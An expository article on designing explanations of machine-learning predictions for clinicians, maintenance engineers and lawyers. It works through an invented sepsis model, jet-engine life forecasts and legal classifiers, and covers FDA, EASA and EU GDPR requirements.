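# Explaining AI predictions to clinicians, engineers and lawyers: what they need and when a deep explanation is possible

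## What it means to explain a prediction to an expert

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to past records. It uses the facts of a new case to produce a prediction, which can be a class, a probability, a number or a recommended answer. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be getting worse, engineers to forecast when a turbine will fail, and lawyers to estimate how a court is likely to rule. The person who receives the prediction is a trained professional who must decide whether to act on it. An explanation is information given with a prediction to show why the model produced it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops and tests such explanations.

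Explainable AI exists because many accurate models are too complex for people to follow. A deep neural network passes its inputs through millions of fitted numbers. A computer can print them all, but *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) points out that the printout is useless to a human reader for anything beyond trivial problems.

Explaining a prediction also doesn't verify it, because a model can be wrong for reasons that someone can state exactly. To verify the prediction, an expert has to check it against evidence outside the model, such as a blood test or the text of a statute.

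### One patient, four depths

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Early fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality, so hospitals screen for it. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a widely used screening model that gives scores from 0 to 100. Epic reports that organizations representing 731 hospitals use the model's second version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

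In an invented case, a patient is on a surgical ward two days after an operation, and the hospital's model outputs a 45% risk of sepsis. If the model is calibrated, about 45 of every 100 patients who get that output turn out to have sepsis. A raw score of 45 need not mean this. In the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the score cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. The physician on duty wants to know why the figure is 45%. The model in this example is small enough to work through on paper and allows answers at four depths.

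The shallowest explanation lists the inputs that mattered. The model outputs 5% for a patient with no warning signs, which leaves 40 percentage points to explain. A feature-contribution method, described in a later section, divides them up: 12.5 points for raised blood lactate, 12 for an antibiotic order that a colleague placed that morning, 8 for fever and 7.5 for fast breathing. Real tools show these contributions graphically. The web calculator in *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers patients with bleeding in the brain, shows features in red if they push the prediction towards sepsis and in blue if they push it away.

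A deeper answer gives the output that the model would have produced for different inputs. With normal lactate the output would have been 26%, and without the antibiotic order it would have been 27%. Removing the order lowers the output by 18 points, although its contribution was only 12, because the inputs reinforce each other in this model and the contribution method splits their joint effect between them. So a contribution is not the amount by which the predicted risk would fall if the input were removed. These figures also don't describe what would happen to the patient. Cancelling the antibiotics would lower the output to 27% but might do the patient serious harm.

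A deeper explanation gives the intermediate findings that led to the prediction. This model first estimates a 75% chance of infection, then a 60% chance that an infection, if there is one, is damaging the organs. Multiplying the two gives a 45% chance of both (0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45). The physician can now dispute a specific estimate, since a clean wound and a clear chest would count against the 75%. This kind of explanation is possible only when the model actually computes such quantities on the way to its output.

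The deepest answer is the complete rule:

| Finding | Infection estimate | Organ-damage estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 25% | 20% |
| Temperature above 38 °C | +20 points | |
| Antibiotic order on file | +30 points | |
| Lactate above 2 mmol/L | | +25 points |
| 22 or more breaths a minute | | +15 points |
| This patient | 75% | 60% |

With this table, the physician can work out the model's output for any patient and see which factors the model doesn't use, such as blood pressure. The physician can also derive all the shallower answers from the table, but nobody could reconstruct the table from the four contributions.

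The sections that follow use this scale of depth as a working tool, but it is not a standard, and other authors divide the subject differently. Sheh and Monteath use "depth" for a scale that runs from which attributes a model used, to how it used them, to how the model arose from its training data. Their last step goes beyond the table above, which assigns 30 points to an antibiotic order without showing where the 30 came from. In a real model, the number would probably come from past records in which patients with such orders often had sepsis. That history matters much more to someone repairing the model than to someone treating the patient.

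### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible if it agrees with what the expert would expect. It can be either one without being the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and complained that researchers often failed to make it.

Suppose the screen shows this sentence next to the 45%: "High white-cell count and fever suggest infection." Most physicians would accept it, and it may be sound medicine, but the model has no white-cell input, so the count can't have affected the prediction. Software that learns to write reasons from human-written examples can easily produce this kind of text, because its training rewards resemblance to what people write. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the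 worst case when the reader is responsible for the decision. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying reasons describe how the model reached it.

By contrast, the line "antibiotic order: +12 points" looks odd, since antibiotics treat infection and do not cause sepsis, but it accurately describes the model. It is also the most useful line on the screen, because the physician can see from it that part of the 45% comes from a colleague's suspicion of infection.

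Something like this happened with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotics as predictors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model reached 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but only 0.62 when they counted just the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded all scores from after the first sign that clinicians were testing or treating for sepsis. Some of that fall could be because patients' records contain little data early in a stay, which the researchers examined separately. Jenna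 Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' own suspicion. Wong and colleagues measured a much higher AUROC for the second version, 0.80 to 0.90, using scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025) describe a flawed image classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A heat map (an overlay marking the regions that most influenced the prediction) would score low on plausibility and high on fidelity, their word for faithfulness, if it highlighted this background. They conclude that evaluators should measure the two independently. They also advise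 checking first that similar inputs get similar explanations, then plausibility, then fidelity, and testing only explanations that pass all these checks in trials with clinicians. This order saves clinicians' time, but applying it strictly risks discarding the implausible explanations that expose a flawed model.

An expert cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for these patients and this use. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)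 calls this an open problem and describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

To explain predictions, the hospital can either use a readable model, whose complete rule a person can follow, like the table above, or use a model too complex to read and add a separate method that explains its predictions afterward. The second kind of explanation is usually called post-hoc. Epic's second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so a clinician who wants reasons for one of its scores has to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

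Clinicians have used readable scores for decades. NEWS, an early-warning score, gives points for vital signs that cross fixed thresholds, and a nurse can add them up. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning models predict sepsis better than such scores but that clinics use them less, partly because they are harder to interpret. However, the systematic review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* found that studies had tested AI models and simple scores on different populations and with different definitions of sepsis. The evidence therefore does not establish that the AI models are consistently better in clinical use, and it is uncertain how much a hospital gives up by keeping a simple score.

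An after-the-fact explanation can fail to match the model without any visible sign. Sheh and Monteath observe that the only way to find such mismatches is to keep testing the model on further cases, and that the end user may be unable to tell this kind of explanation from one taken from the model's own decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models whose weights many researchers had treated as a direct view of the model's reasons until experiments cast doubt on that.

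Whichever approach the hospital takes, it also has to choose between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model. The contributions of 12.5, 12, 8 and 7.5 points explain one patient's score. An explanation of the whole model describes what matters across all patients, which can be quite different. In *Accuracy is not enough*, a study of a sepsis model for emergency departments, a positive blood culture carried the most weight overall. Culture results commonly take a day or more, so they may have played no part in the score of a patient who arrived an hour ago.

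### How an expert differs from a lay reader

An expert can check a prediction against independent knowledge. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Orson Xu says that a clinician comes to the AI's suggestion with a diagnosis already in mind, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the underlying experiments, which involved 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong about a mole, the lay group's accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written explanation from a language model and by 14.6 points with the prediction alone. The errors misled the physicians less, and they did best with no explanation. Their task was harder, however, and the researchers caution against comparing the two studies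 directly.

A professional title also doesn't guarantee knowledge of the case at hand. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew how to solve a problem could check the AI's answer without help, while people who were unsure of themselves were the most easily misled by a short summary of the AI's reasoning. A surgeon looking at an unusual blood result may be closer to the unsure group.

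Experts also have professional duties. Care staff interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) wanted explanations that would help them justify a decision if something went wrong later, and mentioned audits. This may partly explain why experts ask for more than they use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that domain experts consistently wanted conversational systems to explain their statistical methods, and attributed this to the experts knowing how much a method can change a result or how heavily their decisions affect other people. Experts who want an explanation may not decide better with it, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment illustrate.

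Physicians also have little time to read an explanation. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, recommends giving antimicrobials ideally within one hour when sepsis is probable. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, it suggests a rapid investigation, with treatment within three hours if concern persists. The physician can order a lactate test and blood cultures in that time, but the guidelines advise against using any single test to rule sepsis in or out. Staff also have to respond to false alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. If each alert came with an explanation that took five minutes to read, staff would spend two or three hours reading for every correct warning.

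### What the explanation is for

People want explanations for different purposes, and a method that works for one purpose may not work for another. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, listed four: verifying a system, improving it, learning from it and complying with the law. For the people around the sepsis patient, it is useful to distinguish between deciding the case, finding faults in the model, justifying a decision to others and learning something new.

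The contributions help the physician decide the case, chiefly by showing how much of the 45% comes from a colleague's order and how much from the patient's own measurements. Someone responsible for the model's safety needs an account of the whole model or a large sample of cases to find faults, because one patient's contributions cannot show whether antibiotic orders drive the scores for thousands of other patients. Samek and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that had learned that asthma patients with heart problems were less likely to die than healthy people. The records were accurate, but fewer of those patients died because hospitals watched them closely. Using the output to decide who could do without that care would have put them in danger, and a doctor who saw the rule would have spotted the mistake at once.

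An explanation that justifies a decision to a patient's family, an auditor or a court must above all be faithful, because others will later rely on the stated reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates justification from recourse, which concerns how to get a better outcome in future, and from contestability, which concerns challenging a decision already made. A counterfactual such as "With an income €5,000 higher you would have got the loan" offers recourse, but "With normal lactate the output would have been 26%" gives a patient nothing to act on.

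A scientist hoping to learn something new from the model faces a further obstacle, since inputs that predict sepsis may not cause it and may already be well known. One aim of *Accuracy is not enough* was to find candidate biomarkers, but the model ranked blood cultures first, and doctors already used those to look for infection.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes this dependence on purpose. It treats an explanation as a signal whose value is how much it improves a particular decision, which has an unknown state of the world, a set of possible actions and a payoff. For a developer repairing a model, the unknown is the set of correct answers for new cases, the action is the choice of a repaired model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy. For the physician, the unknown is the patient's true condition, the actions are treating or waiting, and the payoff is the patient's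 health. The same bar chart can greatly improve one of these decisions without improving the other.

The team first establishes who has to decide what, how quickly, and what they can check for themselves. It then judges how deep a faithful explanation of the model can go, and only after that chooses a method. This may be a readable model, feature contributions and counterfactuals, similar cases and concepts, or written reasons. The team tests the explanation against the model, then with experts, checking whether it raises their confidence without improving their decisions. If no deep explanation passes these tests, the team still has to decide what to show on the screen. The following sections cover these steps in order.

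## Setting the requirement for clinicians and engineers

Nobody can test the contract clause "the system must be explainable". A supplier could claim to meet it with a chart that clinicians have no time to read. A usable requirement specifies the decision, the time available, what the expert can check independently, the consequences of each kind of error and the depth of explanation needed. Everything except the depth is a fact about the work, so the team can collect it before seeing any model and then use it to determine the depth.

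### Working out the depth

The physician treating the surgical patient with the 45% sepsis output has to decide whether to order more tests and whether to start full treatment, with intravenous fluids and stronger antibiotics. Failing to act on a real case does some amount of harm, *m*, and acting needlessly does some amount of harm, *f*. At a probability *p* of sepsis, acting is better on average when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, or when *p* is above *f* / (*f* + *m*).

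The hospital has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If it judges a missed investigation to be nine times as bad as an unneeded set of tests, the threshold for testing is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Full treatment can do more harm than testing, so the hospital might set the ratio for treatment at 7 to 3, which gives a threshold of 30%.

Without the colleague's antibiotic order, the model's output would have been 27% instead of 45%. Both are above the 10% threshold for ordering tests, so a calibrated probability with no explanation would be enough for that decision. But they fall on opposite sides of the 30% threshold for treatment, so the physician needs to see how the output would change without the order, not just a list of the inputs that mattered. The colleague may well be right, but the physician now has a reason to ask them, and to avoid counting the same suspicion twice.

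The time limit should be in seconds and should allow for false alarms. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, staff would spend 7 to 12 minutes reading explanations for each correct warning, at the alert rates that Wong and colleagues calculated.

The team should also list how long each independent check takes, since a blood culture can't help with a decision due within the hour. If no check will be ready in time, the team should ask the supplier how often the model has been right about similar patients, because a deeper explanation won't replace the missing check.

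### What clinicians do with a prediction

A clinician may accept a prediction, override it, order a test, tell the patient about it and record the reasons. To accept it, the clinician has to know that the model suits this patient and that its inputs are current, since yesterday's lactate may not reflect the patient's condition today. To override it, the clinician needs to know what the model leaves out. The sepsis model does not use blood pressure, so a physician who sees the pressure falling has good reason to think a low output underestimates the risk.

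The intermediate findings are the most useful information for choosing a test. A scan for a hidden infection could change the 75% infection estimate, and a repeat lactate could change the 60% organ-damage estimate. A patient mostly needs the medical reasons in plain words, and the 12 points added for an order are not a medical reason. The written record should include an exact copy of what was on the screen, because the output may change with the next blood result.

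Interviews suggest that clinicians think first about how to act on an AI output. Mingels and Penders (2026, *JMIR Human Factors*) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting, so a single requirement for all clinicians would be too general. A sample of sixteen people in one country can't show how common each need is, but the difference between the groups is a good reason not to let developers write the requirement alone.

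Legal worries also shape these needs. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten US physicians, many of them still in training, a mock-up of a system that recommends drug treatment. Nine would read the patient's summary first, then check their thinking against a standard medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last, which protects their own judgment. Most of the ten also described ignoring the AI if its recommendation differed from theirs, because following it might expose them to liability. But an AI can't catch physicians' mistakes if they heed it only when it matches their view. The explanation therefore matters most when the two differ, and it should begin with any finding the physician may have missed.

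One physician worried that a recorded rejection of the AI's advice could come up in a lawsuit, where someone might ask which guidelines the physician had relied on and how well they knew those guidelines. Mansi and Riedl recommend telling physicians how their notes and audit requests might be used in a legal case. Earlier research that Mansi and Riedl cite found that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, so this worry may not reflect what the law demands.

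Another of the ten said that if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, the omission would be a "huge red flag" about everything else on the screen. But if the model never used that risk, adding it to win the physician's trust would make the explanation unfaithful. Mansi and Riedl suggest surrounding the algorithm's own explanation with information from trusted references. That would help with checking, but their participants judged the screen as a whole, including parts that the researchers had told them did not come from the AI, so I would be wary of relying on a small label to distinguish the reference information from the algorithm's explanation.

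 The requirement can ask for separate panels, and for a trial in which physicians point out which reasons the model used.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to let a professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. It must also work with ordinary medical information, not analyze medical images or signals, and support the professional's decision without directing it.

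The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it reads this test in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6. It isn't binding, and developers may use other approaches that achieve the same thing. FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give:

- the purpose of the product, its intended users and the patients it is for
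- the inputs, with their relevance, how staff should obtain them and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

FDA adds that showing clearly how the logic applied to this patient will help, for example which guideline criteria the patient met. It recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available on request. The recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

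Most of this material helps the professional judge whether the evidence fits the patient, and little of it concerns what the model computed. In one of FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. There is no time pressure, but the software still fails the test because the developer hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs or the details of the datasets, and the professional can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendations. So FDA expects the explanation to give at least the inputs that mattered, which is the shallowest depth, but does not ask for counterfactuals or the complete rule.

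Time pressure can make software fail FDA's independent-review criterion, however good its explanation is. FDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else. A tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight, but the same tool can't if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA also lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. A hospital can still use such an alarm, but its maker can't avoid oversight by adding a better explanation. In a March town hall on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff confirmed that time pressure now counts only under the independent-review criterion.

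The test can also conflict with the Dutch clinicians' wish for guidance on what to do, because software that gives one specific directive fails the criterion on supporting decisions. However, the FDA declines to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion.

Someone other than the physician may need the explanation later. In the UK's National Health Service, safety standards require a log of hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filing explanations of the whole model in the hazard log and explanations of single cases with the evidence that the system works as intended. This is still a proposal, illustrated with a simulated sepsis system, but it is a good reason to write down who will keep the explanations.

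### What engineers need to find out

A maintenance engineer often has longer to decide than a ward physician, but may first have to check whether the reading behind the forecast is accurate. Suppose a model forecasts that a pump will fail within two weeks, mainly because its bearing temperature has risen from 70 °C to 85 °C. The bearing may be wearing out, operators may have started pumping a thicker liquid, the temperature sensor may be failing, or the data link may be corrupting the numbers. A feature contribution of "+30 points for bearing temperature" is consistent with all four causes.

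Other readings can help an engineer tell why a temperature reading is high. If vibration has risen too and the load is steady, the bearing is probably at fault. If motor current and temperature rose together when the liquid changed, the process is probably the cause. A sudden jump in temperature while everything else stays flat suggests a bad sensor, and several unrelated sensors jumping in the same second suggests bad data. The engineer therefore needs to see the suspect reading plotted over time next to the readings that should move with it, which a deeper explanation of the model would not provide.

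*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does part of this for the metro in Porto, Portugal. The system classifies each incoming set of train readings and describes the sensors that are behaving abnormally in a written sentence and a chart. It classified more than 99% of the readings correctly. García-Méndez and colleagues argue that naming the sensors lets maintenance staff identify the underlying problem, but the fault isn't always where the sensor is. Low air pressure at one point can come from a leak several meters away, so a requirement to locate the faulty component should specify a list of parts that could produce the pattern.

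The engineer also has to schedule the work. Forecasting models usually estimate remaining useful life, the time a machine is likely to run before it needs repair or replacement. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) lists costs, spare parts and the effect on production among the factors the schedule must take into account. A single number is a poor basis for scheduling because it doesn't show how much sooner the machine could fail. If the forecast is 40 days and a spare part takes 30 days to arrive, the engineer needs to know whether the machine could plausibly fail in 25.

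### Why late forecasts cost more

Companies usually repair machines before they fail, so records of complete failures are scarce. As Hamilton and Ali note, researchers often turn to public datasets instead, such as NASA's data on the wear of turbofan jet engines. The standard score for forecasts on the NASA data comes from a 2008 competition and penalizes late forecasts more heavily than early ones. A forecast that places the failure *d* operating cycles (roughly *d* flights) too late adds e^(*d*/10) − 1 to the score, and one that places it *d* cycles too early adds e^(*d*/13) − 1. The total is the sum over all engines, and lower is better.

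| Error | Cost if late | Cost if early |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 cycles | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 50 cycles | 147 | 46 |

A late forecast may leave an engine in service when it fails, while an early one wastes part of the engine's life. The penalty grows exponentially with the error, so one forecast that is 50 cycles late adds as much penalty as 23 forecasts that are each 20 cycles late.

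Because of this asymmetry, engineers also need to know that a forecast may already contain a safety margin. Suppose an engine is equally likely to have 20 or 60 cycles left. The midpoint is 40, but the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 36. A model tuned to this score will therefore tend to give forecasts that are short by design, and an engineer who doesn't know this may subtract a second margin. The constants 10 and 13 come from a competition, and an airline would have to replace them with values based on its own costs.

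Zhu, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process*, took a similarly cautious approach to a system that advises on repairing gas turbine parts. They derived four requirements from interviews with the people involved in the repairs. The system should make suggestions and accept corrections, leaving the decision to the engineer. It should use all the data relevant to the decision, and its models should adapt to new kinds of defect. People should be able to understand its reasoning, including how confident the model is in each prediction. The paper cites software pages accessed in May 2022, so the interviews may be several years older than the paper.

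Their model sorts damaged parts into "use as is", "rework" and "scrap". In one example, it gives these outcomes probabilities of 40%, 22% and 38%. The system recommends scrapping the part because it picks the most serious outcome with a probability above a threshold, here 30%. On real company data, this rule cut the share of overly optimistic predictions from 8.0% to 5.0%, but lowered the F1 score by 0.5%, to 88.5%. The F1 score combines the share of each class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

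Zhu and colleagues chose decision trees so that engineers could follow the reasoning, and they count the fourth requirement as met by that choice. They don't report asking engineers to read a tree. The tree also explains only part of the recommendation. Its branches show why "scrap" got 38%, but not why it was chosen over the option with 40%. A faithful explanation also has to include the threshold rule.

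### Europe's draft rules for aviation

Aviation engineers in Europe may soon have to meet formal explainability requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act and could later extend to other areas of aviation.

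The proposed framework includes explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust the demands to their effect on safety. A tool that sorts maintenance reports would not face the same demands as one that advises a pilot during an emergency. In a separate account of its approach, EASA warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Slides from November 2025 show that EASA moved overreliance from its ethics objectives to human factors and put interaction with the AI under explainability. A manufacturer whose system gives good explanations would therefore still have to deal with overreliance separately.

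None of this is final. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not responded to them by September 10. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its concept paper, which precedes the rules, to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. If nobody is present, the first person to read the explanation may be an engineer or investigator reviewing the records afterward. Teams writing a requirement now should note which EASA text they used and expect to revise the requirement.

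### Two filled-in requirements

The figures below are invented, apart from the treatment times and the engine-life score.

| | Sepsis alert on a surgical ward | Life forecast for a jet engine |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The physician waits, orders tests or starts full treatment. | The planner chooses the maintenance visit at which to remove the engine and the part to inspect first. |
| Time | 20 seconds to read the alert. Treatment ideally starts within one hour if sepsis is probable. | One working day to review the forecast. A replacement engine takes 15 cycles to arrange. |
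| Independent checks | Examine the wound and chest, repeat the lactate test, ask the colleague who ordered antibiotics. | Look inside the engine with a camera, compare a second sensor, read the maintenance log. |
| Cost of errors | A missed investigation is 9 times as bad as needless tests (threshold 10%). For full treatment the ratio is 7 to 3 (threshold 30%). | 20 cycles late costs 6.4 and 20 cycles early costs 3.7, until the airline supplies its own figures. |
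| Depth | The main inputs, and the output without any input that reflects a colleague's suspicion if removing it would cross a threshold. The infection and organ-damage estimates are one click away. | The sensors that most changed the forecast, and the forecast without each sensor that may be faulty. |
| Also on the screen | The age of each measurement, missing values, and a note that the model ignores blood pressure. | Readings from the last 50 cycles beside related sensors, a range for the remaining life, and any safety margin already in the forecast. |

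Neither requirement includes the complete rule, because the physician and the planner don't need it for the decision in the first row. The hospital's safety officer and the airline's reliability engineers have to judge the whole model, so they should have a separate requirement.

A buyer can test both of these. The sepsis alert fails if it shows 45% but not that the output falls to 27% without the antibiotic order. The engine forecast fails if it gives 36 cycles with no range, or if the planner can't tell that the model has already allowed for the greater harm of being late.

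## Setting the requirement for lawyers, and what the law demands

Most explanation methods give only the cause of a prediction, meaning the inputs that influenced it. A physician or a maintenance planner can use that kind of explanation, but lawyers usually want a justification, which consists of a legal rule, the facts that bring the case under it, the authority for reading the rule that way, and an argument connecting them.

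Suppose a model gives an employee a 70% chance of winning a claim for unfair dismissal. The largest contributions to that estimate are 12 points for which tribunal hears the claim and 9 points for the phrase "without warning" in the file. The lawyer can't argue either of these to the tribunal, and has to argue instead that the statute requires a fair procedure, that the employer held no hearing, and that earlier rulings treated the lack of a hearing as unfair.

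The lawyer doesn't need that argument for every decision, though. Say a claim is worth €50,000, a hearing would cost the client €8,000, and the employer offers €30,000 to settle. With a 70% chance of winning, the hearing is worth 0.70 × €50,000 − €8,000, or €27,000 on average. The offer is better at any probability below 76%. A calibrated probability may be enough to decide whether to settle, together with a warning about anything the model couldn't have known, such as an appeal ruling from last month. The lawyer needs the argument if the client turns the offer down.

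### What lawyers make of highlighted text

Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) ran an early test, reported in *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, in which legal professionals judged explanations of a legal text classifier. They saw passages in which software had marked the fragments that most influenced the classification. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, recalls that the lawyers found these markings alien and hard to get used to, because lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument. The study was partly a pilot, and its classifier predates today's language models.

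Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found much the same problem with a stricter test. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the text behind its predictions. For ten cases, a legal expert read only the extracted text and judged whether it supported finding a violation and whether it was enough to conclude there was one. The text failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases with one method, and in seven with the other, MaRC.

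MaRC had scored well on automatic measures of faithfulness. Blanking out all the text lowers the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Leaving in only MaRC's extracts prevented about 61% of that drop, compared with 25% for text chosen at random. So the extracts did influence the model, but the lawyer still couldn't use them. Many were scraps such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Another expert, selecting text from the same cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs that kept the events in order. That selection was also shorter, at 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with MaRC's 5,183.

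The sample is small, with ten cases and one reader. Some of the failure also comes from cutting the text into short pieces, which a developer could fix by showing whole sentences. But even in whole sentences, the text that caused a prediction doesn't necessarily justify it. If a date raised the predicted chance of a violation, a faithful explanation has to include the date, even though no lawyer will find it persuasive.

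The lawyer's objection may also reflect a real flaw in the model. According to *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), earlier research showed that a classifier can be highly accurate without learning all the conditions that define its domain. A legal model like that could predict most past cases correctly and then fail on a case that depends on a condition it never learned.

### The case for justifiable AI

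Górski argues that consumers need "justifiable" AI and not merely explainable AI. The argument relies on a distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give written reasons based on the law, not to describe which neurons fired while deciding the case. In Górski's view, technical explanations often tell a bank's customer how the model computed its decision rather than what justifies it.

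Credit scoring is Górski's main example. A refused applicant might learn that being 55 years old contributed 40% to the rejection, or that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, and neither statement gives a legal reason for the refusal. A justification would set out the facts of the application, the relevant law and contract terms, and the argument connecting them to the refusal. Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the case file and the technical explanations. Because such models can make things up, including legal citations, Górski would add a layer of logical rules written by experts.

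However, the applicant in this example would want to know about the age figures, since they are evidence of discrimination. Górski accepts that an explanation can be useful in this way, and also warns that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender. But a justification written separately from the model could leave all of this out. A bank employee who opens the file after the model has refused a loan can usually find a respectable reason, such as high debts. The applicant may really have high debts, even if they are not why the model refused the loan.

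The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A judge who can't write convincing reasons for a ruling may change the ruling, so having to write them affects the decision. Reasons that a bank writes after a model has produced the decision don't affect it. They would work like a judge's reasons only if someone with the authority to approve the loan wrote them before the decision became final.

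In the 2016 Loomis case in Wisconsin, a court had used COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending, when sentencing a defendant. Górski recounts that the courts let the system's workings stay secret because there was a separate rationale for the decision. The defendant could read that rationale but couldn't check whether the score had relied on something improper. A requirement for lawyers should therefore cover both the justification for a decision and its cause, and include evidence that the two agree.

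### What EU law requires

The FDA's independent-review test concerns what a professional can check, but the main EU duties are owed to the person affected by a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. National courts disagreed about how much information this required. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only how much each factor counted across all cases, not how it had counted for the person asking.

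The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit. According to the judgment, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong.

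An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should get what amounts to the complete rule: the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have test cases, in the form of a list of scores the company had produced with the same formula over about a year, so that she could check the company's explanation.

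The Court of Justice requires a less deep explanation. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A formula alone is not enough. The Court added that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling people how far different data about them would have led to a different result. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) stresses that the explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision.

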